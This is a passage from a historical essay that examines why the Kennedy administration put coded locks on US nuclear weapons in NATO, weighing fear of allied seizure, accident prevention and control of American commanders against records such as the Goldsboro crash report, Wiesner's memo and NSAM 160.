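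The administration tripled the number of warheads meant for allied forces before it fitted the first lock, which it would probably not have done if allied seizure had been its greatest fear. Concern about custody helped delay the deliveries for more than a year while officials studied how to protect the weapons, but it did not outweigh Washington's promises to its allies.

### Which allies the Americans feared

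In early January 1961, Holifield asked the outgoing Eisenhower administration not to send Congress an agreement for nuclear cooperation with Italy. He raised the possibility of a coup, the shortage of American custodians, and the cost and vulnerability of the Jupiter bases. Eisenhower sent the agreement anyway. In its February report, the committee went further and opposed building Jupiter sites in Turkey, partly because it thought the country politically unstable. Turkish army officers had overthrown the government in May 1960. The report suggested that NATO rely on submarine-launched Polaris missiles instead.

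Within the administration, Pender complained that the Joint Chiefs had cited political reasons for giving certain Turkish forces atomic weapons on alert, although nobody had referred the question to the State Department. The exclusion of Turkish strike aircraft from the 1962 deliveries is consistent with distrust of Turkey, but the record of the briefing includes no reason for the exclusion.

The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". The Americans at the bases could not reach the warheads unless the host country's crew lowered the missiles. One American officer in the launching van wore the keys needed to fuel and fire them. The observer thought that if someone removed this officer, a determined group could eventually reach the electrical circuits and launch a missile, even if a combination lock replaced his key.

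His report also casts some doubt on the scenario of a colonels' revolt. American officers at NATO headquarters calculated the missiles' targets, and nobody at the sites would have known how to aim one at a place inside the country. A Jupiter would therefore have been of little use to rebels in a civil war. But they might still have been able to fire it at its preset target, which could have started a far larger war.

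Holifield discussed France at the September 1962 hearing, shortly after gunmen had fired on President Charles de Gaulle's car. He thought that de Gaulle was almost holding the country together by force of personality, and that if de Gaulle died, power might pass to people who sympathised with the Communists or with "the Algerian terrorists". Holifield called Germany more stable, politically and militarily.

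That remark is weaker evidence about Germany than it first appears. Holifield was discussing whether to give France secret nuclear information, including submarine designs, not where to put the locks. He was also speaking just after an attempt on de Gaulle's life, when a country could be more stable than France without being very stable.

The evidence shows more clearly that West Germans had the opportunity to seize American nuclear weapons than that American officials suspected they would. The April 1962 team visited a German air force base where F-84 fighter-bombers stood on alert with American nuclear bombs, and *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* describes the arrangements there. German personnel decided who could enter the alert area, and the team's permission to enter had arrived from German headquarters only the day before. An American custodian with a pistol stood beside each aircraft,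 and a German guard with a machine pistol stood close to him.

The custodian could use his pistol only to save his own life or if the German air force asked him to. Nobody was supposed to be alone with a bomb, but that rule was meant to have two Americans watch each other, and here a German guard was watching the American. Once the aircraft was in position, the bomb needed only a final arming step, which the pilot carried out in the air.

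The base had two aircraft on alert and expected to have four by July. Around March 1963 it was due to switch from bombs with removable capsules to sealed-pit bombs carried by F-104s.

This is first-hand evidence that German crews could have taken off with American bombs, but much weaker evidence that anyone expected them to. The observer found almost no Communist activity in the area and little sign of a hostile political climate, so Holifield's concern about infiltration hardly applied there. The observer himself feared that an allied force would act alone in a crisis, which fits West Germany better because the Berlin crisis was less than a year old. But he did not name a country when he described that risk, and censors have removed many other country names from his report.

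At the White House briefing in May, Senator John Pastore asked whether the issue was "at bottom a German problem", and Alexis Johnson of the State Department answered that it was NATO-wide. They were discussing the need to resume deliveries, not the risk of seizure. Gilpatric had just argued that the United States could not ask the Germans to raise twelve divisions and hold a large part of the front without giving them the same weapons as their neighbours, so Pastore probably meant German demands for weapons.

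Fear of West Germany is therefore one plausible reason for the locks, but the evidence for it is indirect. The evidence is stronger for Italy and Turkey, because the committee recorded its doubts about both countries when it recommended the locks. The case of France shows that Holifield worried about unstable governments in general, but it adds little about the locks.

### Seizure, use and the interests of the host country

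One objection to the allied-control reading is that a lock does not stop anyone from taking a weapon. Pender made this point in July 1961 when commenting on Stern's proposal for a mechanical or electronic lock, which Stern called an "interlock". Stern thought it would help the United States meet the legal requirement of custody.

Pender disagreed. He took custody to mean that Americans physically guarded the weapon from everyone else, and control to mean preventing unauthorised use. The interlock provided control but not custody, because an ally could still drive away with a locked bomb, so it might not settle the dispute with the committee. But he thought the interlock would probably remove the main motive for seizure, because a bomb that will not detonate is much less worth stealing.

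His answer works well for the cases that worried the observer in 1962. A pilot or missile crew that wanted to fire during a crisis would gain nothing from a locked weapon. It works less well for a government that wanted to study the bomb's design or bargain with it. The observer thought the air force's existing rules did more to keep allies from learning about the weapons than from using them. If he was right, the lock would have strengthened the weaker protection, the one against use.

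Pender also listed what the interlock might do about three problems: an American or allied commander firing too early, an order arriving too late, and allied troops seizing a weapon and using it. An electronic interlock that did not rely on the existing communications network could deal with early firing and seizure, and might help with late orders, but Stern had said it was some years away. A mechanical interlock was available, or soon could be. It would greatly reduce the danger of allied troops using a seized weapon and would also help with safety, but it would do little to stop American commanders from firing early.

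In mid-1961, allied use was one of the problems the government could most easily address. This may have made it a natural starting point even for officials who were equally worried about American commanders. Pender was one of them. In the Joint Chiefs' paper, he was most disturbed by the impression that units in the field would fire when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

Another objection is that the host countries may have wanted the locks for their own reasons. Italy is the obvious example. The evidence that it demanded a share in decisions about use is weak, since it had accepted the stockpile without asking about use. But according to Pender, American negotiators reported that the Italians repeatedly raised safety and looked to the American embassy for reassurance. Pender warned that a single accidental detonation could wreck the whole stockpile programme. An Italian government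 could have welcomed a lock on safety grounds.

A lock under American control added another American veto over the Jupiters and made it harder for Italian troops to fire them without permission. It would not have given Italy a greater say in their use. The second launch key already allowed an Italian officer to block a launch. Pender thought an electronic interlock might let several countries share control in new ways, but that would have required Washington to share control of the device with its allies.

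Italian ministers could still have benefited from a lock that the Americans controlled, because they had at least as much reason as Kennedy to keep a Jupiter missile out of the hands of rebellious officers. In a rebellion, a lock aimed at allied troops would also have protected the allied government.

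## The evidence that accidents drove the demand for locks

The Army produced a report in 1955 on how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion the military could accept, and Sandia built on it in 1957, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*. The Army's report came about five years before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy began complaining about custody at allied bases. The accident-prevention reading is that the locks were part of this longer effort and that the United States adopted them mainly to make nuclear weapons safer.

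Sealed-pit weapons made the risk harder to dismiss, but senior officers still played it down. In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs called it a "negligible factor", and in August a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). But after a nuclear mishap at an American air base in Morocco, George Vest, a political adviser at the American command in Europe, wrote in March 1958 that accidents would become more likely as nuclear stockpiles in Western Europe grew.

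### Locks in the early safety studies

In the RAND study of October 1958, Iklé paired sensors, which help prevent accidents, with locks, which help prevent unauthorised use. The study is therefore early evidence that people working on safety wanted locks, but not that they wanted locks to prevent accidents.

*Nuclear Explosion*, a post on the blog Isegoria, reprints a reminiscence that appears to be Iklé's. The writer recalls studying at RAND the risk that a single airman with access to a weapon could set it off without authority. If the writer is Iklé, he remembered the human danger best. But he is imprecise about dates, describing weapons as having no safety locks only "until 1957", a year before Iklé's study.

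Sandia's first large safety study, of February 1959, is better evidence for the accident-prevention explanation. Carl Carlson, a young physicist who apparently drafted it, used the term "abnormal hazards" for dangers as different as a weapon detonating spontaneously and an "overzealous" officer detonating one. He estimated the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. He also wanted weapons to resist human error, sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions".

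According to the National Security Archive, the air force was already planning to lock the arming controls in its bombers. Other ideas under consideration included a "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm, and arming by remote control. These measures, which resemble the later permissive links, came out of work on the safety of American bombers more than a year before the committee toured the allied bases.

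Carlson feared even a single accident because public and diplomatic reactions might force the United States to cut back its nuclear forces, or someone might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. He accepted that weapons kept ready for use could never be perfectly safe and called nuclear safety a matter of "playing percentages".

### Stern's briefing for Acheson

On 21 February 1961 Marvin Stern, the Defense Department research official who wanted to bring the lock to NATO Europe, briefed Dean Acheson. The State Department's record has the heading "Safety and Stability of Nuclear Weapons". Stern had recently spent six months studying American strategic weapons and had found a serious danger of nuclear accident. He gave five examples of equipment going wrong:

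- Four weeks earlier, a B-52 bomber had lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina. As one of its bombs fell out, safety devices on the bomb moved to the armed position.
- Stern himself had found a weapon in a storage depot with at least one safety device in the armed position.
- A battery of Nike Hercules missiles, half of them with nuclear warheads, had launched one by mistake. That missile had a conventional warhead.
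- A Matador, an early cruise missile, had also launched by mistake, and all its safety devices had moved to the armed position. It had a training warhead.
- The warhead of a Jupiter missile had detonated, though without a nuclear explosion.

Stern then turned to human failures, which he blamed on "idiots and super patriots". At a depot in Seneca, New York, a serviceman had screwed together two parts of a warhead and closed all its circuits. Stern said the warhead would have exploded at once if it had contained one more item, whose description censors have cut from the record. He thought the situation in the NATO area was at least as bad.

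Stern gave Acheson a list of mishaps before turning to the remedy, coded control, and this order is some of the best evidence that the locks were meant to prevent accidents. Stern described coded control as a fairly elementary step that the United States had taken to increase "safety and stability" and that NATO could copy. Along with the order to attack, headquarters would send airborne bombers something that the crew would apply to the weapon. Newer weapons would not work without it. Censors have removed the details.

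However, Stern traced the device to American command problems that were separate from the mishaps on his list. He said an enemy could destroy the top headquarters in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk with only a few weapons. The military thought retaliation would still happen, because aircraft commanders would realise that war had begun and attack on their own. Stern thought such an attack would miss many targets, and he also feared that a crew might attack by mistake. Lincoln Air Force Base was only forty miles from the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, near Omaha. If a bomb went off by accident at the headquarters airfield, an aircraft commander on alert at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and think that the Soviet Union had attacked.

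This example gives a better safety argument for the lock than the equipment failures do. A lock could not prevent a fire at Omaha from setting off a bomb, but it could stop the crew at Lincoln from responding to the accident by starting a war. Someone could therefore want locks because of accidents. But the lock would work by restraining an American officer, so the example also supports the commander-control reading.

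Near the end, Acheson asked to hear more about command and control, and Stern replied that "up to this time he had been talking mostly of accidents". The remark confirms that accidents took up much of the briefing, but it also suggests that Stern saw command and control, where he had placed the lock, as a separate subject. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the briefing, suggested giving host countries a code too, so that no one could launch a weapon without both codes. The notes do not record anyone claiming that a code would have prevented the five equipment failures.

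### What "accidental or unauthorized" meant

Six days before the briefing, Holifield had sent Kennedy the summary of his report on the tour. In his covering letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), he listed the parts that deserved the president's attention. The list began with the introduction, on the possible consequences of an "accidental or unauthorized detonation" in the NATO system, and ended with suggestions that could make the weapons "much safer against accidents or unauthorized use".

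Accidents come first in both phrases, but the order matters little, because between them Holifield wrote of "unauthorized use and accidental detonations" under the fictional custody system. He evidently thought poor custody could lead to either. The letter is good evidence that the committee was worried about accidents when it asked for better controls, although Holifield's later remarks to Lemnitzer might lead a reader to doubt that it was.

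Accidental and deliberate unauthorised detonations can reasonably be treated as one worry, partly because both dangers had grown for the same reason. In October 1961 Sandia Corporation reported that wide dispersal and quick-reaction alerts had greatly increased the chances of both. The results could also be much the same. A nuclear explosion at an Italian base would kill the same people whether a short circuit caused it or a lieutenant set it off deliberately, and Moscow might respond before finding out which had happened. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, likewise grouped accidents, false alarms and mischief among the ways a war might start.

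But the people who grouped the two dangers together proposed different remedies for each, which suggests that they were separate worries. Sandia listed its recommendation for coded control under deliberate acts. It wanted officials to consider such systems for all weapons on ready alert and all weapons with non-American forces, so its concern extended beyond the allies. The committee's full report proposed new means of arming and disarming weapons to prevent misuse. Its main proposal on accidents was to have more Americans with the technical training to deal with a damaged weapon.

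Alternatively, officials may have mentioned accidents to win support. This would have been a sensible tactic, because everyone wanted to prevent accidents, while talk of coups or disobedient officers was likely to offend someone. Holifield's letter provides little evidence of this. He was writing privately to the president, discussed accidents openly and did not soften his criticism of allied bases, so he was probably not using accidents to hide a concern about allies.

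"Accidental or unauthorized" has since become a stock phrase. Weaver's recent paper on weapon safety, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, still says that no "accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation" has ever happened. The phrase's use in a document about locks is therefore weak evidence of the motive for them.

### The Goldsboro crash

In a fact sheet, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes directly from the Goldsboro crash to Kennedy's order for locks, which it says he gave to reduce the risk of "accidental or unauthorized" detonation. The crash cannot have started the demand for locks, because Iklé had proposed them in 1958 and Agnew was looking into a lock in 1960. But it could have made the demand more urgent, since Kennedy had been president for four days when it happened and Stern put it first on his list a month later.

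The bomber was on airborne alert, carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs. Bickelman (1961), who worked for Sandia and reached the base on the night of the crash, described the accident in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The bomber stayed over the ocean to burn off fuel, but the leak grew, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. The pilot headed back and was testing his control of the aircraft before landing when it broke up. Five of the eight men on board survived. They reported that all the bomb switches had been in the normal safe position when they bailed out.

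Both bombs fell free, and Bickelman examined what was left of them:

| Part | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Ran for 12 to 15 seconds, until the impact stopped it |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Pointed to "arm", but the contacts had not moved to the armed position |

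The crew normally pulled the safing pins with a cord from the cockpit, so that the arming rods could come out when the bomb dropped. This time the aircraft pulled the pins out as it broke up. The first bomb then went through the same steps as in a real attack. According to a 1987 Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), a crush switch delivered the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. The arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still on "safe", so there was no nuclear explosion.

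The second bomb hit the ground before its timer had finished. The 1987 review says that its high explosive went off, but Bickelman, who was at the site, reported that neither bomb detonated.

Sandia's engineers agreed on which switch had prevented a nuclear explosion but disagreed about how reassuring that was. Bickelman concluded that the safety features on both bombs had behaved normally. Parker Jones, also of Sandia, reviewed the case in 1969 and was alarmed that a single low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". He judged that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

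Jones had the better argument. A Sandia film that Wellerstein describes mentions some thirty incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated accidentally. McNamara was also alarmed, and in January 1963 he told officials that only "the slightest margin of chance" had averted a nuclear explosion.

A coded switch in the first bomb's firing circuit could have been a valuable second barrier. If the crew had not received the code, the firing signal would have met two open switches instead of one. The bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact, so the coded switch would probably have survived. It would also have been harder to close by accident, because a 28-volt signal could operate the arm/safe switch, while a coded switch needed a preset number that stray current was unlikely to produce. As an illustration, if each switch had a one in 100 chance of failing in such a crash, and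 the failures were independent, both would fail in only one of every 10,000 crashes.

The failures might not be independent. The impact damaged the second bomb's arm/safe switch so badly that its internal parts came loose and the pointer turned to "arm". The same impact could have broken a coded switch too.

Sandia's immediate response to the crash, in a second report by J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, was to recommend speeding up a modification to remove the cords that had pulled out the safing pins. The modification, which was already under way according to the National Security Archive, directly addressed what had gone wrong and did not require a code. Kennedy's later order for NATO weapons would not have covered the bombs on a Strategic Air Command bomber flying from North Carolina.

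### Human error and accidental launches

The main objection to the accident-prevention reading is that a coded lock did little against fires and crashes, as the six cases discussed earlier showed. Officials who mainly feared accidents had other devices to choose from. Sandia was already adding sensors to stockpiled weapons, work that Stevens dates to 1959–1961. A sensor could protect a weapon from careless handling without anyone having to send a code to the front in wartime.

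The best reply is that many of the accidents officials feared involved human mistakes. In its October 1961 report, Sandia Corporation rated the chance that a weapon would go off through a spontaneous fault as extremely low compared with other hazards, and the chance from fire, shock or stray current as relatively small, though never negligible. It was more worried about human behaviour, which it called the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. Keeping alert weapons with allied forces added to the problem, because language barriers could cause misunderstandings in training and foreign crews might react to unusual situations in ways that Americans did not expect.

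If people were the weak point, a device that limited what people could do with a weapon was a reasonable safety measure. The lock could have helped at Seneca, because a coded switch inside the warhead would have left one circuit open after the serviceman screwed the parts together, unless he had bypassed it. It would also have stopped a "super patriot" without the code who decided for himself that a war had begun.

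A lock would also have helped in the accidental launches, although Stern counted those as mechanical failures. Sensors are a poor defence against an accidental launch because the missile really is flying, which would explain why all the Matador's safety devices moved to the armed position. A coded lock would have stayed locked, because nobody had sent the code. Sandia thought a coded system could prevent a missile from arming after an unauthorised launch and destroy it soon afterwards. The same system should have worked after an accidental launch.

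So the lock would have helped in more of the cases on Stern's list than the objection implies. It would not have helped with the Jupiter warhead, but it would have been a useful backup at Goldsboro and for the weapon in the storage depot, and it might have been decisive in the two launches and at Seneca. Someone concerned about accidents could therefore plausibly have supported the locks. There is less evidence that officials chose them for this reason, since Stern linked the lock to command and Sandia recommended it to guard against deliberate acts.

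### The locks in histories of nuclear safety

Eric Schlosser, a journalist, did more than anyone to publicize Goldsboro. He obtained Jones's paper with a freedom-of-information request and published *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear weapons accidents, in 2013. Wellerstein, who heard him speak that year, credits him with an elegant statement of the always/never problem. A coded lock fits easily into a history built around that problem, because "never" covers both a pilot acting without orders and a bomb in a burning aircraft. But because it covers both, we cannot infer from Schlosser's statement which danger the buyers of the locks had in mind.

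Sandia's own histories also cover the locks alongside accident prevention. Stevens described his speciality as preventing "accidents, incidents, and other unwanted events", and Schlosser called Stevens's account the best and most thorough history of nuclear weapons safety. If Sandia had developed the locks mainly to prevent accidents, Stevens was well placed to say so and had good reason to.

Stevens gave a different purpose for the locks. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his account, Sandia first called the devices "Prescribed Permission Links" and developed them to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons deployed overseas. Stevens was writing about forty years later and mainly from Sandia's point of view, so his account is better evidence of what the engineers were trying to build than of what Kennedy wanted. "Unauthorised use" could mean use by American officers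 stationed overseas as well as by allies.

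## Kennedy's 1962 order and the control of American commanders

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO's commands or on its way there, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He gave no reason in the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which is better known as NSAM 160.

The allied-control reading does not easily explain why the order included American forces, because a lock on an American squadron's bombs does little to restrain a German or Turkish pilot. Their inclusion is the main evidence for the commander-control reading, which holds that the United States adopted the locks mainly to keep American officers from using weapons without the president's order. But officials also had a diplomatic reason to lock American weapons, since allied governments might have taken locks on their bombs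 alone as a sign that Washington did not trust them.

### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy had asked Wiesner how quickly the government could fit locks to the weapons overseas and how much extra money the Atomic Energy Commission would need. Wiesner replied on 29 May, eight days before the order. He told Kennedy that the choice of weapons to lock depended on what the locks were for, and he listed four possible objectives in order of technical difficulty:

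- **Stopping a lone psychotic.** Wiesner thought that existing measures had already achieved this at least in part, and that the locks would probably settle the matter.
- **Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.** He gave no verdict, because he considered the question beyond the scope of his review.
- **Preventing unauthorised use "by our own or allied military forces" in a period of high tension or in combat.** He thought the locks "would certainly deter" this.
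- **Making sure that an organised group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized.** He thought nobody could fully achieve this without a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock.

Wiesner was most confident in his judgment of the third objective, which covers both American and allied forces. He declined to judge the second, although it was closest to Holifield's complaint about custody.

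None of the four objectives concerns accidents, such as a fire in an aircraft carrying a bomb or a stray current in an arming circuit. Wiesner knew about such accidents, because he had taken part in the February 1961 meeting at which Stern described several of them to Acheson. He may have left them out because he knew that a lock did little against fire and impact. Even so, the omission is some of the best evidence against the accident-prevention reading, because Wiesner was writing to Kennedy in secret, a week before Kennedy made the decision.

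In the Defense Department's broad sense of "safety", though, Wiesner's first and third objectives would both have been matters of safety.

### The five options

Wiesner asked three questions about which weapons should have locks. Should they go on all the weapons overseas, or only on the most dangerous ones, which had a high yield and long range and could be launched quickly? Should American forces' weapons have them as well as the allies'? Should weapons based in Britain have them as well as those on the Continent? At his request, the Atomic Energy Commission worked out the cost and completion date of five programmes, each of which covered everything in the one before it.

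| Option | Weapons to be locked | Completion | Total cost | Spending in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft normally on Quick Reaction Alert, four per squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
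| III | All weapons for allied forces, including those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | Option III, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American aircraft and missiles based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | Option IV, plus the American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

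Kennedy chose option V. The $23.3 million that the administration then requested from Congress is almost exactly its full price.

An official worried mainly about allied seizure would probably have bought option I first. It covered the allied weapons that were closest to use, and it was the cheapest and quickest programme. The fuller copy of the memorandum includes the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy in this option. Steven Bellovin, working from a censored copy, guessed in a history of the locks on a Columbia University website that the option was for Germany or France, because the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He may have been partly right about Germany, since the option also covered allied alert aircraft, some of which were flown by German squadrons.

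Option III is a more direct test of the view that the locks were for controlling allies, because it would have locked every weapon meant for an ally. Kennedy chose option V, which cost $13.2 million more than option III and would take eight months longer to finish. The extra money was for American weapons. About $5 million was for weapons mostly on the Continent, and the other $8.2 million was for those in Britain and on the carriers, which made the step from option IV to option V the most expensive.

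American forces in Europe had many weapons to lock. Lemnitzer (1962) sent Bundy figures that September in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*. The American air force had 27 squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe, with 45 aircraft on alert, and 48 cruise missiles were also ready to fire. The navy had two attack carriers in the Mediterranean.

Fear of seizure can explain a little of the extra spending. Some of the American squadrons were in Italy and Turkey, where a rebellious local army could have surrounded the base, and any base in West Germany might have fallen to a Soviet attack. But the Partridge task force had already judged the safeguards against seizure adequate for weapons meant for American forces. Seizure is an even weaker explanation for the carriers, because no Italian or Turkish officer could reach a bomb on an American ship.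 Only the first and third of Wiesner's four objectives gave much reason to lock a carrier's bombs, and on a carrier both concerned Americans.

Locking American weapons as well added so little to the cost that Kennedy did not need a strong reason to include them, so we should not infer much from his willingness to pay for it. Wiesner called the cost of locking everything "relatively small". The extra $13.2 million was less than one per cent of the $2 billion that McNamara had proposed adding to the defence budget in February 1961. Congress had to commit the whole sum at once, but most of the spending would come later. Up to June 1963, option V would cost $2 million more than option III and no more than option IV.

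He may also have thought he was doing what Congress wanted. Whatever Holifield said later, his committee had recommended in its report links for all the weapons in NATO Europe. An official who read that literally could have seen option V as the way to carry it out.

### The case that Kennedy wanted to control American officers

Kennedy's strategy gave him a reason to worry about his own commanders. Under "flexible response", American forces would first meet an attack without nuclear weapons and use them only if the president decided to. An American artillery officer who fired a nuclear shell early could preempt that decision, just as an allied pilot could. The risk was most obvious over Berlin, where a clash between small units could have started a war. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy asked McNamara for stronger control over the nuclear weapons in Europe.

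The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to its published records on national security policy, reports some opposition among the Joint Chiefs to the new strategy's idea of "managing" a whole war to limit casualties. The Chiefs warned in 1961 that an "overly inhibited" policy could weaken "the offensive spirit" and the will to win. McNamara, by contrast, was still writing in 1963 that a war fought with battlefield nuclear weapons would probably escalate. Some in the administration feared that officers, particularly in the air force, favoured striking the Soviet Union first.

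In the spring of 1962, weeks before Kennedy's order, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, criticised a draft of national security policy for paying too little attention to "the threat of uncontrolled nuclear weapons systems". He may have been concerned about the control of American commanders, but he may instead have meant the arms race.

Relations between the president and the generals were poor in other ways. Walter Poole, in the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961–1964, describes the chiefs' dealings with civilian leaders in 1961 and 1962 as "often awkward and even confrontational". The failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 had lowered Kennedy's opinion of all the chiefs. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the air force that summer, struck civilians as too warlike in a crisis. This helps explain why Kennedy might have wanted a physical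 check on his officers, but Poole is describing general distrust, not a discussion of locks.

Wiesner's memorandum is more direct evidence. He included American forces in his third objective and recommended developing an improved electronic lock to build into "all future weapons", so that a president would always have the option of using the lock. He did not limit this recommendation to weapons for Europe or for allies. Kennedy ordered urgent research on more advanced links, and in August 1963 officials considered one for the Minuteman missiles in the United States.

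The main objection is that Kennedy's order did not cover the American commanders who could do the most damage. Bellovin says that rogue American officers were not the original reason for the locks, although he does not consider the danger negligible. He quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, and worried that Power "was not stable". Power's bombers in the United States were not in a NATO command, so the order did not cover their weapons. If Kennedy had mainly feared a general starting a war on his own, he would have had more reason to lock those weapons first.

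Kennedy probably did not distrust the supreme commander in Europe either. In 1962 he chose Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for that post, which put Lemnitzer in charge of the weapons Kennedy was ordering locks for. The two disagreed about strategy, but Kennedy would hardly have given him those weapons if he thought Lemnitzer might use them without permission.

The commander-control reading is more plausible if the danger was a loyal, lower-ranking officer, such as a battery commander who had lost contact with headquarters and thought he was about to be overrun. He might fire because he believed the president would have wanted him to. Commanders in Europe already had orders not to fire without specific authority, and OpEd News reports that these orders also covered final preparations for firing. A lock would make it much harder for a frightened officer to disobey them.

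During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after he signed NSAM 160, Kennedy wanted a similar guarantee for the Jupiters in Turkey, which had no locks yet. According to the history on the Columbia University site, the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's orders, told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Kennedy evidently cared that no one launch without his permission, but we cannot tell from the order whether he distrusted the Turkish crews or the American officer with the second key.

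### The Joint Chiefs' resistance

The Joint Chiefs remained unconvinced after Kennedy's order. On 8 September 1962 the Joint Staff, the Chiefs' staff officers, briefed Bundy on the weapons in Europe. According to the scripts that Lemnitzer sent afterwards, they assured Bundy that "administrative and physical safeguards" already guaranteed that no American weapon could be used until the president authorised it. They discussed the locks under the heading "Nuclear Problem Areas".

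Kennedy had asked for a schedule for installing the locks. On 11 August the Chiefs sent McNamara what the briefing officers called a schedule for "possible installation". "Possible" may have meant only that Kennedy still had to approve the dates, but it also fits the objection Lemnitzer made, ten days after the briefing, to locking American-held weapons.

Lemnitzer described the general problem to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a dilemma between "adequate control" and enough "responsiveness and flexibility" to make the weapons effective. He feared that a failure of communications would leave American weapons unusable, which is indirect evidence about how he expected the locks to work. If every American unit had kept its own number in a safe at the site, a broken telephone line would not have mattered. It would have mattered only if someone higher up had the number. So Lemnitzer apparently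 expected, or at least feared, that the locks would take some control away from officers in the field.

Other preparations suggest the same conclusion. McNamara had ordered a study of communications in Europe to comply with what the briefing officers called the president's desires. The study was to trace the network from every nuclear weapons site up the chain of command to Norstad's American headquarters. Norstad also had orders to send mock release messages to the sites at random, without warning, and to report what went wrong. The Joint Staff expected results by 1 October.

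The tests of the links to every site suggest that the officers there were not going to keep the codes themselves, since they would then not need to receive them. The tests are not conclusive, because Norstad needed reliable communications to send an order to fire even without locks, and the committee had already complained about the telephone lines. The study also did not cover communications above his headquarters. If the codes were to stay there, the locks would restrain his subordinates but not Norstad.

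Some of the military's objections were practical, and engineers could address those. Two Sandia technicians joined a survey of NATO's weapons, which led Sandia to develop a new device within six weeks. The briefing officers told Bundy that Sandia was making rapid progress on locks that met more of the military's requirements.

### The case for treating everyone alike

Officials in the White House and the Defense and State Departments had been telling Holifield's committee that the United States must follow a principle of "uniformity" in its nuclear plans for NATO. Several members objected in a letter to Kennedy on 14 May 1962, two weeks before Wiesner's memorandum. Officials were therefore already making this argument before Kennedy chose option V, and did not invent it afterwards to defend his choice.

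Holifield gave Lemnitzer an example at their September meeting. The government had recently decided not to give two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) to allied squadrons on Quick Reaction Alert, and had then removed them from American alert units as well. If Holifield was right about the reason, officials had been willing to weaken American squadrons so that allied ones would not look inferior. Putting the same lock on the bombs of American and allied squadrons was a small concession by comparison.

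The allies would have noticed if only their squadrons' bombs had locks, because American and allied squadrons worked under the same NATO commander and their crews would have known which bombs needed a code. In May, Gilpatric had wanted the Germans to have the same weapons as their neighbours. An official with that view would not have wanted to explain to Bonn why German squadrons needed locks when American ones did not.

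In his order, Kennedy told McNamara that when he drew up the installation schedule, he should consult the secretary of state about "political problems" that arose because some weapons were for American forces and others for allies. This hints that Kennedy was thinking about the difference between the two. These political problems are the only consideration he mentions in the order other than money or technology. But they concern the schedule, and he had already decided which weapons to lock.

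Holifield said he wanted the United States to use the links "in a discriminatory way" and immediately turned to uniformity, but he did not say that uniformity was the reason for locking American weapons. His staff's notes for the meeting treat the links and uniformity as separate topics, and the example under uniformity is the hydrogen bombs. He also admitted that Kennedy's advisers probably did not want absolute uniformity. They worried more than he thought they should about treating one nation differently from another.

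Officials could have meant equal treatment among the allies, or between the allies and the United States. Holifield objected mostly to equal treatment among the allies. He thought it absurd that giving one ally an Honest John rocket should oblige Washington to give it to all. Lemnitzer agreed, remarking that on this principle NATO would have fifteen strategic air forces. Equal treatment among the allies can explain the step from option II to option III, which cost $2.1 million and added weapons for British forces. Britain already had its own nuclear weapons and had little reason to steal an American one.

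Only the second kind of uniformity can justify the extra $13.2 million, and the example of the hydrogen bombs supports it. This explanation fits the American squadrons on the Continent, because allied squadrons there had similar aircraft and bombs. It fits the carriers less well, because German pilots would not have compared their bombs with those aboard ships in the Mediterranean. Option IV, which left out the carriers, would therefore have removed most of the visible difference for $8.2 million less. Officials may still have preferred option V because "every weapon in a NATO command" was an easy rule to explain and left the services no exemption to argue over.

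### Stein and Feaver on the problem of control

Kennedy did not have to choose between these reasons, and the main books on the locks treat control as a problem involving more than one group of people. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver 1987) begins with the factors behind the first decision to develop the locks. Its publisher describes the wider problem as preventing the use of nuclear weapons by accident, by terrorists, by allies or by "battlefield commanders acting on their own". This list is broader than Wiesner's because it includes accidents, but it describes a problem throughout the history of nuclear weapons, so it does not show that accidents influenced Kennedy in 1962.

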